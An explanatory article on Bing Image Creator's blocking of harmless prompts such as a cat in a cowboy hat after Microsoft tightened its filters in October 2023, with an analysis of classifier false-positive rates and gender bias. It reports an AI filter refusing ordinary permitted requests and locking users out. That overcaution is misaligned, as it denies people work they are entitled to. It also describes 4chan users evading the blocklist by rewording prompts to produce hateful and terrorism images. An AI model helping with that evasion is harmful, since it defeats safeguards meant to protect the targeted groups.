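# Bing Image Creator's blocking of harmless prompts in late 2023

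## Why did Microsoft tighten Bing Image Creator's filters in October 2023?

Bing Image Creator is a free Microsoft service that makes pictures from text prompts. Around the start of October 2023, Microsoft switched it to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's new text-to-image model. Within days, people were using it to make antisemitic caricatures and pictures of cartoon characters carrying out the September 11 attacks. Microsoft responded that it was putting guardrails in place. Users then found the service refusing ordinary requests, including one for "a cat with a cowboy hat and boots", as Endicott reported in *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft*.

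Microsoft never published what it changed in the filters, or when. It is reasonable to infer from the order of events and the company's statements to reporters that the offensive pictures led to the tightening. The service had also been refusing harmless requests, an error known as overblocking, for months before anyone made the cartoon pictures.

### The service and its new model

In October 2022, Microsoft offered Image Creator as a limited preview in a few markets, using the older DALL-E 2. Ben-Zur wrote in *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing* that the company was deliberately taking its time, and pointed to OpenAI's filters against violent, adult and political content. On 21 March 2023, Microsoft opened the preview to English-language users worldwide and began adding the tool to Bing's chatbot and the Edge browser. Microsoft's *Create images with your words*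 (2023) described OpenAI's safeguards "plus additional protections" from Microsoft. If the system detected that a prompt could lead to a potentially harmful image, it would block the prompt and warn the user. This test was broad because it covered what the model might draw, including things the user hadn't asked for.

Bing Image Creator's content policy prohibits adult content, graphic violence, hate speech, harassment and deliberate deception, among other things. It also bars any content that "depicts an act of terrorism", whether or not the image praises the act. A picture of SpongeBob flying a hijacked airliner would seem to break that rule, even if it was meant as a joke.

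DALL-E 3 then made the tool much better at producing whatever people described. In *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*, Microsoft advertised closer attention to the details of a prompt, more photorealistic results, and more accurate hands, faces and lettering. It also reported that users had already made over a billion images with the service. Microsoft promised that every picture would carry an invisible watermark recording when it was made and that it came from an AI, and that a moderation system would remove "any images that are harmful or inappropriate", such as those involving nudity, violence, hate speech or illegal activities. The post did not mention that this system might also refuse harmless requests.

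Mikhail Parakhin, an executive who regularly posted about Bing on X, announced on Friday 29 September that DALL-E 3 should reach all users that evening, according to Neowin's *Bing Image Creator officially supports DALL-E 3*. Media Matters' *4chan users are generating images nazi imagery and other propaganda* dates the general launch to 3 October, after roughly a week in which only selected users had access. On either date, Bing had the model before OpenAI's own ChatGPT, whose paying subscribers were still waiting for it on 10 October, according to Lazzaro (2023), *The promise, and perils, of generative AI's visual realm*. Anyone, whatever their motives, could use Bing to find out for free what the new model would draw.

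### Two checks, seen from outside

Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) gives the clearest description of the filters. For it, investigative journalists tried out prompts in the first week of October and found two checks.

The prompt filter checks the user's words before the model generates an image. If a prompt fails, the service shows a "Content warning" and stops. Prompts containing "Hitler", "Auschwitz" or "torture" all failed, and Bellingcat concluded that the filter seemed to rely on a blocklist, a fixed list of words that cause a refusal. The image filter checks the picture after generation has started and before anything appears on the screen. If it blocks the picture, the user sees the message "Unsafe image content detected", which means that the wording had passed the prompt filter.

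Bellingcat guessed that Microsoft used a blocklist, and the pattern of errors supports this. The word "Nazi" failed every time, while more specific names from the same history often went through. A list of banned words would produce that pattern, but a filter that weighed the meaning of the whole prompt should have caught both. Microsoft probably had more than a list, though. *Building the New Bing*, written by Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's vice president in charge of search and AI, was published in the week of the March launch. It said that the company blocked both prompts and images and would keep improving its "classifiers", which are models that score how likely a text or picture is to break a rule. Ribas did not explain which check used one.

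### Refusals before October

People began complaining about overblocking within a day of the March launch. Shane Parr, a Twitter user, sent Parakhin a screenshot in which the single word "Bing" had triggered a content warning. Neowin's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator actually flagged Bing with a content warning* (2023) quotes Parakhin's reply: "We seem to be overblocking quite a bit..." In a second post, Parakhin called the tool "overly restrictive with sensitive queries", explained that Microsoft "had to be on the safe side at launch", and said the company would fix the problem gradually as feedback came in. Ribas also acknowledged that week that the refusals could be frustrating, and pointed users to an appeal process.

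Other refusals from that spring look just as odd. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quoted one Reddit user who typed "American Flag" and was told that someone would need to review the request. Another reported a ban for requesting "an excited Redditor trying Bing's new Image Creator". That prompt contains the word "Bing", so it may have triggered the same entry that Parr did, although Microsoft did not confirm this.

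More complaints appeared on social media in July, and the technology site PiunikaWeb collected them. One user could not get even "a simple apple". Others saw every prompt come back as "against content policy", and some lost access for an hour because the system had counted the refused prompts as violations. A temporary fault that produced the wrong error message would explain these posts at least as well as a strict filter would. The user who asked for an apple said the tool was not working "today", and some people got around the error by switching to a PC. A rule against particular prompts would not explain either detail.

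The September case is better documented because a reporter tested it. On Tuesday 26 September, a user of the forum Hacker News noticed that Bing would not draw "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius". The technology news site 404 Media tried variations, and the results it reported in *Et Tu, Bing?* make little sense as a policy. Bing blocked "Julius Caesar petting a cat" and "Marcus Aurelius riding a unicorn" but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" alone. It also accepted Nero, Caligula and Commodus, whose reputations are far bloodier than Marcus Aurelius's, as well as Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler. It blocked Hitler, Stalin, Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

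404 Media guessed at two explanations. The system might have connected Caesar's name with the well-known painting of his assassination, but that would not explain why Marcus Aurelius was blocked. Or a wave of requests might have triggered some defence against abuse, since jokes about men thinking of the Roman Empire were common on social media at the time. Microsoft's spokesperson confirmed neither explanation, telling the site that the company was taking "a measured approach when blocking prompts" and that the tool might therefore refuse prompts that "could be harmful even if not perceived that way". The spokesperson did not say how an apparently harmless image, such as a Roman general petting a cat, could cause harm, but said the company would "adjust and tune the experience" as feedback arrived.

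By the last days of September, Bing Image Creator was already refusing harmless prompts, and Microsoft had twice defended the refusals as caution. The company had not yet faced a week of press coverage about pictures the filters had failed to stop.

### The reports of 4 to 6 October

The coverage began on 4 October with 404 Media's *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*. Users had been making pictures of SpongeBob, Mickey Mouse and the Nintendo character Kirby flying planes at tall buildings, and the reporter had made some too. The pictures were news because the service was, according to the article, "heavily filtered", with a ban on real people and a long list of forbidden themes that included terrorism. Users could get past the word list simply by replacing a forbidden name with a general description.

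Kotaku explained in *Microsoft Bing AI Generates Images Of Kirby Doing 9/11* (2023) why such pictures are hard to stop. They literally show only a cartoon character in a plane and some generic skyscrapers, and the viewer infers the connection to 9/11. No single word in the prompt is objectionable, and arguably no single object in the picture is either, so a filter that checks words and objects can catch the joke only by treating planes and skyscrapers in general as suspect.

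That same week Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, also got Bing to produce Mickey Mouse with an assault rifle and Disney characters as guards at the Abu Ghraib prison. Stella Biderman, a researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, told Motherboard that people should ask who, if anyone, such pictures harm. By that standard, much of this material did little more than embarrass Microsoft and the characters' owners.

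On 5 October, 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* described something worse, an organised campaign on 4chan, an anonymous message board with a large far-right following. A thread there invited people to make "propaganda for fun". An accompanying guide told them to generate images, add captions to make them look like political advertising, and post them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. The first picture in the guide seemed to use the same trick as the cartoon pictures, with an Orthodox Jew in the cockpit. According to Lazzaro, the guide allowed any image software but linked to Bing as the "QUICK METHOD".

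The most detailed report, from Bellingcat, followed on 6 October. It described photorealistic antisemitic caricatures that 4chan users had made with Bing, and a fake Pixar poster about the Holocaust with the studio's logo. Using an archive of the board, Bellingcat counted 254 posts since 1 October that mentioned Image Creator's web address. The count is a rough guide to interest in the tool, but not to the number of offensive pictures, because it includes posts with no offensive picture and misses pictures posted without the link.

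Bellingcat also ran test prompts through three competing products, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Stable Diffusion. None of the four refused a prompt that put Winnie-the-Pooh in the role of a Nazi commander, so Bing was not unusually permissive on that test. But Bing's model, DALL-E 3, handled complicated scenes that the others could not, reproduced company logos faithfully, and included more explicit Nazi symbols. Bellingcat concluded that the model had improved a great deal and the moderation had not kept up. This helps explain why the trouble came in October, even though the tool had been public since March. OpenAI told Bellingcat that Microsoft ran its own safety measures for DALL-E 3, which left Microsoft responsible for the problem.

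### The "twin towers" block and the timing of the change

The Verge's *Bing's AI image generator tries to block 'twin towers' prompts* (2023) reported that some of the site's writers had made pictures like those in 404 Media's story. When the reporter tried again that week, after contacting Microsoft, "twin towers" produced a content warning. A colleague got the same result using only "the World Trade Center" as the prompt. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that Microsoft added the terms because a journalist had asked about them.

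That reading is doubtful, because Kotaku had already listed "Twin Towers" and "9/11" among the banned phrases. The OECD's AI incident database dates Kotaku's article to 4 October in its entry *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters*. Mezha.Media's *Bing users created an image of the 9/11 attack* (2023), which summarised 404 Media's reporting on 5 October, also described the names as blocked. The prompt behind 404 Media's SpongeBob picture described the buildings without naming them, which suggests that the name would not have worked. The Verge's writers may have used similar wording in their first attempts. Microsoft would not tell The Verge whether the block was new, but most likely it was not, or not entirely. The block did little good in any case. The Verge updated its article on the evening of 5 October to add that reworded prompts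 still produced the towers, while someone who wanted a plain picture of the old Manhattan skyline could no longer ask for the towers by name.

Better evidence of a change comes from the company's statements and the timing of a user's complaint. Microsoft told Bellingcat, The Verge and Motherboard in identical words that some people were using the tool in unintended ways and that "we are implementing a range of guardrails and filters". The present tense suggests work was under way that week. According to Media Matters, a spokesperson told the news site Ars Technica that the company would investigate the reports and "take action as needed". After the weekend of 7 and 8 October, a user complained to Parakhin that the image filter "got overzealous over the weekend". Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft: We're Improving The Bing Image Creator Moderation System* (2023) reproduced the complaint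 on 12 October.

A deliberate tightening of the filters is a more likely cause of the extra refusals than the switch to DALL-E 3. The user placed the jump in refusals about a week after DALL-E 3's rollout at the end of September, just after the worst of the press coverage. DALL-E 3's more realistic pictures might conceivably have triggered an unchanged image filter more often, but refusals should then have jumped at the rollout.

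## Which harmless prompts were blocked, and how did Microsoft respond?

The best-known refusals date from around the weekend of 7 and 8 October 2023. A Reddit user reported that Bing had rejected "a cat with a cowboy hat and boots". At about the same time, Jez Corden, managing editor of the news site Windows Central, reported that it had rejected "man breaks server rack with a sledgehammer". Windows Central also found that Bing was blocking pictures that came from Bing's own "Surprise me" button. This is better evidence of a fault than either prompt, because no user had typed anything. Mikhail Parakhin replied for Microsoft in two one-line posts, and a spokesperson later conceded that there might be "some instances of overcorrection".

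### What Bing refused

The cat in boots is the clearest case of a harmless prompt being blocked. It doesn't appear to break anything in Microsoft's content policy. The user posted it to r/OpenAI, a Reddit forum about OpenAI's products, according to AIPressRoom's *Microsoft Lobotomizes Bing's Image Generating AI*, a repost of an article from the technology site Futurism. Endicott wrote only that Bing had blocked the prompt "for some reason".

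The sledgehammer prompt is less clear-cut because it describes a man smashing something. Futurism tried variations and found that the word "sledgehammer" alone did not cause a refusal. Bing drew "Donald Duck wielding a sledgehammer" and a man taking one to a giant marshmallow. Futurism does not mention rerunning Corden's exact prompt. The word "breaks" or something in the finished picture may have caused the original refusal, or Bing might have accepted the same prompt on another try.

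On 12 October, PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of 'Microsoft's Censorship'* reported more complaints from Reddit. One user had asked for people dancing on a cake, but Bing returned a woman in a ballerina dress standing next to a cake. The user then entered a description of that picture as a prompt, and Bing blocked it. If the description was accurate, Bing had refused to draw a scene it had just drawn.

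The "Surprise me" button makes a random picture for people who don't have an idea of their own. A Reddit user noticed that Bing would sometimes create the picture and then immediately block it. Windows Central tried the button and got the same result about a third of the time, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft reins in Bing AI's Image Creator*. Microsoft's own software chose the subject, so the blocks can't be explained by what users typed. It is far more likely that the image filter was making mistakes than that Microsoft's random ideas were producing rule-breaking pictures a third of the time.

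The figure of a third is uncertain, though. TechRadar does not give the number of tries, so the figure could be based on only a few clicks, and it doesn't measure how often Bing refused prompts that people had written themselves. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts* gives the rate as around 30 per cent and credits The Indian Express. That looks like the same figure, rounded, and probably isn't from a second test.

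### Complaints on Microsoft's support forum

Users also reported problems on Microsoft's support forum. The opening post of *Bing image creator every prompt blocked* (2023) says that Bing "randomly blocked one" prompt and then blocked everything, including prompts that had worked before. Even "a photo of an orange with the insides of a watermelon" failed. This description suggests a different fault from the one that blocked the cat prompt. If every prompt failed, the problem was probably with the account or the service rather than the content of the prompts.

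Other posts in the thread look more like overblocking. One user changed only the colours in a prompt, from red to blue, and it stopped working. The same user got a prompt through by removing the word "cartoon", and complained that it had become hard to get Bing to draw the full bodies of animals, or lions at all. Another user ran into trouble after switching from an Indian theme to an Egyptian one. Bing then rejected even a prompt it had accepted five minutes earlier.

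Some of the refused prompts named copyrighted characters. Users asked for Spider-Man in a Power Ranger suit, Seymour Skinner from *The Simpsons* dancing in the moonlight with a character from the video game *Overwatch*, and Salem, a white-haired witch from the animated series *RWBY*. These requests were harmless in the ordinary sense, but pictures of Mickey Mouse and Kirby had just embarrassed Microsoft, and the company may have wanted fewer pictures of famous characters in general. The *RWBY* fan reasonably objected that if copyright was the reason, Microsoft should have said so in the message instead of calling the picture unsafe.

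The thread's opening question is dated 20 October, later than the accepted answer (11 October) and several further replies (17 October). Microsoft moved the thread from an older support site, and the move may have garbled the timestamps. The answer dated 11 October mentions that others were reporting the same issue, which fits that week's press coverage. Four of the replies dated 17 October are timestamped within 75 minutes of one another, three of them within about six minutes. If those times are right, something may have gone wrong on that day in particular. The thread is good evidence of what people complained about even if the timestamps are wrong, though it would then be poor evidence of when they complained.

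### Lockouts

Some users were also banned. PetaPixel wrote that Bing had reportedly locked out the person who asked for the cat, although the other articles that repeat the cat prompt mention only a refusal. PetaPixel also described a user who posted a series of strange but inoffensive pictures made before being banned. In another support thread, *Banned from Bing AI* (2023), a user asked Microsoft on 20 November to lift a ban that had followed attempts to draw a female wolf character. The user had included the word "breasts" in the description, along with "SFW" (safe for work), and blamed the ban on the system assuming the image would not be safe for work.

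Microsoft's suspension rules would explain how harmless prompts could lead to this. Under the current version of Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*, repeated violations of the content policy may lead to an automatic temporary suspension, and multiple suspensions may lead to a permanent one, which the user can appeal. That version is much later than 2023, but users described a similar pattern at the time, including hour-long suspensions in reports that PiunikaWeb (2023) collected in July. In *Bing Dall-E 3 image creation was great for a few days*, fjtorres5591, a reader of Corden's article, recalled that an earlier version of the tool refused several variations on a very tall blonde woman beside a man of normal height and imposed a block after three attempts.

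If the system counted mistaken refusals as violations, it punished people for naturally rewording a harmless prompt until it worked. In the logs, this looks much like trying to get around the filter.

### Who ran tests and who repeated them

At least nine technology and news sites covered the refusals within about a week, but only Windows Central and Futurism described tests of their own.

Corden's article came first, under a headline complaining that Microsoft had "predictably lobotomized" the tool after a few good days. Neowin's *Microsoft is looking into some aggressive content filtering in Bing Image Creator* combined Corden's sledgehammer example with the cat example from Reddit and added Parakhin's first reply. On 9 October, OnMSFT's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator faces content filtering issues with DALL-E 3 integration* (2023) repeated Neowin's report and added one user's post, "Can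 hardly generate anything at all." TechRadar based its article on Windows Central's and credited it. The same freelancer wrote TweakTown's *Strict censorship of pics is reportedly making Bing Image Creator unusable*, which also drew on Windows Central.

PetaPixel gathered Reddit posts and concluded that Microsoft seemed to have taken "the strictest approach of any AI image generator thus far", but it ran no test and did not compare Bing with any other generator. Stewart Baker complained on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that Bing seemed to apply broad rules "even more broadly than anyone would expect".

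Futurism's tests are the most informative because the reporters changed prompts a little at a time. Bing still drew "Donald Duck flying a plane into New York City", but it gave a content policy warning if the prompt mentioned towers or had the duck fly into the city "angrily". It did allow a prompt for Donald Duck walking angrily into a gym. Neither the plane nor the anger was enough to cause a refusal, so at least some of the new blocking depended on how words combined. Futurism saw this as a sign of a little more nuance, but called the cat example an "obvious false positive failure".

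### Microsoft's three replies

On Sunday 8 October, a user on X named Quinton wrote that "even inoffensive word patterns are triggering false positives" and asked for insights. Parakhin, who had recently taken charge of Windows as well as Microsoft's web products, answered, "Hmm. This is weird - checking". Neowin read this as a sign that the refusals were unintentional, unlike the deliberate strictness of the March launch. That is probably right about the individual refusals, but the overall tightening may have been deliberate, since Microsoft had told reporters days earlier that it was adding filters. Parakhin could have known about the new filters without expecting them to block harmless prompts.

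Parakhin next replied on Wednesday 11 October, to the user who had called the image filter overzealous. He wrote, "Yes, we received some reports, looking deeper, improving the moderation system." Quinton had complained about word patterns and this user about the image filter, so if both were right, both of Bing's checks were making mistakes.

News sites read more into the second reply than Parakhin had written. Endicott's headline suggested that Microsoft might soon fix the tool's "biggest flaw". OnMSFT's *Microsoft to revamp Bing Image Creator moderation system amid users critiques* (2023) promised a revamp and attributed a longer, more polished sentence to Parakhin just above his actual post. TweakTown expected the strictness to come down "at least a notch". Parakhin had given no date and had not said that the filters would become looser. But he was answering someone who found the system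 overzealous, so "improving" it most naturally means fewer mistaken blocks.

Microsoft gave its fullest reply to Futurism, whose reporters had found that Bing would make a photorealistic image of a man but not of a woman. A spokesperson wrote that as Microsoft continued to adjust its filters, "there may be some instances of overcorrection", and that the company was refining them in response to feedback. The statement appears in AIPressRoom's *Bing's AI Refuses to Generate Photorealistic Images of Women, Saying They're "Unsafe"*, another repost. The repost is undated, and Futurism says only that it ran its test on a Monday. That Monday was 9 October at the earliest, because the article looks back on the tightening, and probably later, because Futurism had covered the first refusals separately that week.

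By speaking of overcorrection, Microsoft accepted that some of the blocked requests were fine. This was a change from late September, when it had defended the Julius Caesar block as caution. The term also implies that Microsoft had been correcting an earlier problem. Futurism named the cartoon terrorism pictures as the cause, but the spokesperson's quoted words do not mention them.

According to IBTimes UK, which reproduced an 11 October post about the blocking, Microsoft also told users within Bing that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake" and directed them to the content policy for help with their prompts.

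### How strong the evidence is

Apart from Microsoft's own admission, the best evidence that the tightening caused the refusals comes from Corden's zombie prompts. PetaPixel quotes Corden as saying he made "a range of cartoony zombie apocalypse fan art" one week and found such prompts blocked the next. This is the only before-and-after comparison by a single named person. It is good evidence that the filters had changed, provided that the prompts were similar in both weeks. It is a weaker example of overblocking, because TechRadar describes the pictures as violent and as featuring copyrighted characters, and a reasonable policy might exclude them.

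It is much harder to tell how common the errors were, because nobody outside Microsoft could count the refusals and the company published no total. People whose prompts worked had no reason to post about it. Users had also made over a billion images with the service by the time DALL-E 3 arrived. If a filter wrongly blocked one request in ten thousand, it would produce 100,000 mistaken refusals over a billion requests, so even a low error rate could lead to many sincere complaints.

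DALL-E 3 brought in so many new users that Microsoft had to add processors, Neowin reported. More users would mean more complaints even if the filters had stayed the same, which could explain part of the wave of complaints in October. It would not explain the blocked zombie prompts or why the random-picture button failed a third of the time.

Evidence that Microsoft later relaxed the filters is thin. On 12 October, Search Engine Roundtable wrote that the company had resolved some of the issues while others remained, but gave no examples. About a day later, TweakTown found users on X still complaining that Bing was flagging nearly every picture as unsafe. In the only documented reversal, the prompt for a photorealistic woman began to work after Futurism's reporters contacted Microsoft. Microsoft may have loosened the filter generally or fixed only that prompt, or the result may have varied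 from one attempt to the next.

Any improvement did not keep users satisfied for long. Windows Latest (2024) reported in December that content moderation had made the tool worse, and that Bing had restricted terms such as "short black hair" in the publication's tests. By then Microsoft had announced newer OpenAI models for the service, so these refusals may have had a different cause from those of October 2023.

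## How can a safety filter reject a harmless picture?

Microsoft never published how Bing's filters worked, so nobody outside the company can say for certain why Bing refused the cat in boots. The best documented comparison is OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a technical report on the safeguards OpenAI put around the same model in ChatGPT. The report is dated 3 October 2023, the week of the offensive pictures, and includes measured error rates for one of OpenAI's filters.

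OpenAI's figures can illustrate how such a filter goes wrong, but they don't measure how often Bing's did. OpenAI told Bellingcat that Microsoft ran its own safety measures. In January 2024, it told the technology news site GeekWire that it had added safeguards for "our products, ChatGPT and the DALL-E API", a list that leaves out Bing. Some of OpenAI's work may still have reached Bing. In the same statement, OpenAI said it had filtered the underlying model's training data and developed classifiers that steer the model away from harmful images. In the system card, it also thanked the Bing team and Microsoft's safety teams for their help with safe deployment.

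### Checking the words

OpenAI used several safeguards in ChatGPT. It could decline a request, classifiers scored the conversation for rule-breaking, and blocklists caught particular words. ChatGPT also rewrote requests into more detailed prompts, and other classifiers checked the finished picture.

The simplest of these, the blocklist, refuses any prompt that contains a listed term, regardless of the other words. If Bing's list contained Julius Caesar's full name but not "Caesar" alone, that would explain why "Caesar" got through and a harmless scene with a cat that used his full name did not. 404 Media found that the full name failed every time, which is consistent with a blocklist. According to IBTimes UK, Bing also told users that it blocked some words.

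Rewriting a prompt can avoid some of these refusals. When a test prompt asked for LeBron James as a jockey, ChatGPT changed the name to "a professional basketball player" and the model drew the picture. It is unclear whether Bing rewrote prompts at all, but it evidently didn't replace Caesar's name. Rewriting can also introduce errors. In an example from OpenAI, rewriting a prompt about tiny potato kings in a potato palace added a middle-aged man and a young woman to the crowd. A user who asked for a scene without people could therefore get people in it, which gives an image filter more reasons to block the picture.

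A text classifier scores the whole prompt, so it can take more context into account than a blocklist can. But it still has to predict what a picture will look like before the picture exists. OpenAI found that prompts its text moderation tool had marked as unsafe could still produce safe images, so a filter that refuses such prompts can block harmless pictures.

### Checking the picture

In an image filter, a classifier scores the finished picture, and the service withholds the picture if the score is above a set threshold. The user never sees the picture, so it is very hard for them to tell why the service withheld it. The classifier may have misjudged a harmless picture, or the model may have drawn something that broke the rules even though the user hadn't asked for it. In the second case, the filter worked as intended even though the prompt was harmless.

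OpenAI documented this second kind of case in an early version of DALL-E 3. The model occasionally produced a suggestive or borderline suggestive image when asked for "An individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park", with snacks on a checkered blanket. It sometimes did the same when asked for a close-up of a shocked woman called Sarah or for two men chasing a woman. OpenAI wrote that the problem affected images of both sexes but was particularly noticeable in images of women.

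The early model also drew public figures whom nobody had named, for example when asked for "a famous pop-star". In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI counted about 3,500 images containing public figures, although that total includes people whom users had asked for by name. OpenAI then added a filter to catch such images. Someone who typed an innocent request for a pop star could have the image blocked without knowing that the model had drawn a real one.

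### Why the same prompt can pass and then fail

DALL-E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random visual noise and gradually turns it into a picture that fits the prompt. Different noise gives a different picture, so one attempt at the picnic might show a man in a jumper and the next a woman in a low-cut dress. The classifier scores each picture separately. If the scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the same prompt will be accepted one time and blocked the other.

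This could explain why a prompt stopped working within five minutes for the user in *Bing image creator every prompt blocked*, though Microsoft might also have changed the filter in between. It could also explain why Bing blocked a description of the picture it had just drawn, of a woman standing next to a cake. A plain blocklist would have treated the same prompt the same way every time, so intermittent refusals suggest the image filter is responsible, as long as nobody has changed the settings.

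How often a user notices such errors depends on how many pictures in a set must fail before the service refuses the request. Bing could return four pictures for one prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless pictures, and its errors were independent, refusing the whole request whenever any picture failed would block about 19 per cent of harmless requests. Refusing only when all four failed would block about one in 160,000. Microsoft didn't say which rule it used.

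In practice the errors would not be independent, because four pictures from one prompt tend to look alike. A prompt that produces one picture near the threshold will probably produce several, so some harmless prompts might fail repeatedly while most never fail.

### How OpenAI trained its filter for sexual content

The error rates in the system card are for a classifier that detects what OpenAI calls "racy" images, meaning those that could contain nudity or sexual content. The classifier uses an existing model, CLIP, to turn the picture into numbers that describe its content, and a small added model to turn those numbers into a safety score. OpenAI left CLIP unchanged and trained only the small model, which needed a large number of pictures labelled as racy or not.

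Getting accurate labels was difficult. OpenAI began by running users' prompts through its text moderation tool and giving each picture the same label as its prompt. If the tool marked a prompt as unsafe, the picture went into the training set as racy, even when it showed nothing objectionable. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to flag some innocent pictures.

Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI cleaned the labels using a Microsoft service that scores how likely a picture is to be racy. The service also gives a yes-or-no verdict, but OpenAI found that unreliable and set its own cut-off. Staff ranked the pictures by score, checked a sample of 1,024 by hand, and used the results to choose the score at which a picture should count as racy. OpenAI used this cut-off to relabel the training pictures. The threshold for blocking pictures in ChatGPT was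 separate, and OpenAI did not publish it.

OpenAI also wanted to catch pictures where only a small area was offensive. It took 100,000 harmless pictures and pasted part of a racy one over a fifth of each. It then made matching copies with a harmless patch in the same place, so that the classifier would not learn to flag every picture with a patch. When checking non-square pictures, OpenAI scored three overlapping sections and used the highest score. One small detail can therefore block an otherwise ordinary picture.

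OpenAI tested the classifier on a set of images called eval1. The first version caught 88.9 per cent of the racy images and wrongly flagged 22.3 per cent of the harmless ones. The final version caught 88.1 per cent and wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent. Most of the improvement came from better labels. Adjusting the training settings lowered the false alarm rate to 16.9 per cent, and the first round of cleaning the labels with Microsoft's service then lowered it to 9.6 per cent.

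The later changes did little to improve results on eval1, but they helped with difficult pictures. On a set of 64 racy images, many with only a small offensive area, the first version caught one and the final version caught 50.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

A filter that catches 88 per cent of bad pictures and wrongly rejects 10.4 per cent of harmless ones can still reject more harmless pictures than bad ones, because most services handle far more harmless pictures.

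Take 10,000 pictures and assume that 1 per cent of them break the rules. That gives 100 rule-breaking pictures and 9,900 harmless ones. If the service blocked every picture that OpenAI's classifier flagged, the results would be:

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking pictures caught, out of 100 | about 89 | about 88 |
| Harmless pictures blocked, out of 9,900 | about 2,208 | about 1,030 |
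| Share of all blocks that are mistakes | about 96% | about 92% |

The final version makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but about 92 per cent of its blocks are still wrong. With the same 1 per cent of bad pictures, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent for only half of its blocks to be wrong.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent. If 10 per cent of the pictures broke the rules, only about half of the final version's blocks would be mistakes. The share of such pictures probably rose on Bing in early October, when people were deliberately trying to make them, but Microsoft published no figure.

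A test set also differs from live traffic. OpenAI didn't describe what was in eval1. If it contained many borderline pictures, such as people on a beach, the classifier would make fewer mistakes on everyday requests for cats and landscapes.

When OpenAI's classifier flagged a picture, the system sent the prompt back to DALL-E 3 and used the classifier to guide the new drawing away from what had triggered the flag. The user could therefore get a slightly different picture instead of an error message. With this method, only 0.7 per cent of a set of prompts chosen to provoke unintended suggestive images still produced them. OpenAI still planned to experiment with its thresholds, because too much intervention could make the pictures worse. Bing refused requests outright, even if it also redrew some pictures.

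OpenAI's recent system cards for image models don't give a false positive rate. The *System Card* (April 2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 does report that, in the standard mode, the image check caught 87.3 per cent of 685 rule-breaking pictures and the prompt check caught 77.2 per cent. Together they caught 96.1 per cent, because a bad picture had to get past both. A harmless request also has to get past both, so adding a check can only increase the number of mistaken refusals, unless the company loosens the other one.

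The filters have changed since 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a model trained to reason about the intent of a prompt now checks both the request and the finished picture. That should help with a case like Caesar and the cat, where the intent is obvious. But OpenAI tested the system only on prompts designed to produce forbidden images, so the results don't show how often it refuses ordinary ones. For an earlier image model, OpenAI (2025) tracked unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe pictures.

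### Why a woman and not a man?

Futurism's test shows that the errors affected prompts for men and women differently. Its reporters asked Bing for a "photorealistic image of a man" and got several, but Bing refused when they changed "man" to "woman". The error message quoted in the article, which AIPressRoom reposted, came from the image filter.

Small changes in wording were enough to get a picture. "Image of a woman" produced three headshots and "photorealistic image of a female" produced four, so neither "woman" nor "photorealistic" can have been a forbidden word. Futurism doesn't say how many times it tried each prompt. If it made only one or two attempts, random variation could account for some of the difference.

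A user of r/bing, a Reddit forum about Bing, reported a more lopsided result. The user had made 18 images of a clothed male cartoon wolf in a gaming room, but got 12 refusals in a row after changing "male" to "female". Chance is a poor explanation, because even if Bing had refused half of all attempts at random, a set of 12 attempts would all be refused only about once in 4,000 times. The user also claimed that about 90 per cent of prompts containing "female" failed, including some for female lions, but this was a rough estimate from someone already annoyed.

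The history of OpenAI's filters suggests why the correction affected the woman and not the man, which Microsoft's talk of overcorrection does not explain. OpenAI wrote in the system card that women were over-represented among the pictures its filters had removed from the training data as sexual. It gave two possible reasons: public image collections contain more sexualised pictures of women, and the filter may have learned a bias of its own.

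For the previous model, DALL-E 2, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering out violent and sexual images made the word "woman" 14 per cent less frequent in the captions, compared with 6 per cent for "man". OpenAI had deliberately made these filters very strict, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the training images, and most of the removed images broke no rule. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broadest filters, partly to include more pictures of women in the training data.

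Microsoft's image-scoring technology may have had a similar bias. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), journalists ran photos through a Microsoft moderation tool, which scored two women in underwear at 96 per cent for raciness and two men in underwear at 14 per cent. One of the journalists, a man, scored below 22 per cent bare-chested and 97 per cent in a bra. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that initial results did not suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women. The journalists' examples are too few to settle the dispute. The tool was probably the service that OpenAI used to clean its labels, or a closely related one. If so, some of the bias could have passed into OpenAI's classifier.

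Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three other classifiers on thousands of photos of people that they treated as safe for work. All three wrongly flagged women more often than men, though the gap was small for one of them. The widest gap came from a classifier built like OpenAI's, with a small added model on top of an unchanged CLIP. It wrongly flagged 18.5 per cent of the pictures of women and 0.7 per cent of the pictures of men in one collection, and 5.1 and 0.8 per cent in another. When the researchers examined which parts of a picture had raised the score, they often found a woman's face. In one case, the woman was standing beside a man who was showing far more skin.

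It is therefore likely that Bing's image filter scored pictures of women too high, that DALL-E 3 drew women more suggestively than men, or both. This is an inference, because nobody outside Microsoft has tested the filter itself or seen the pictures it withheld.

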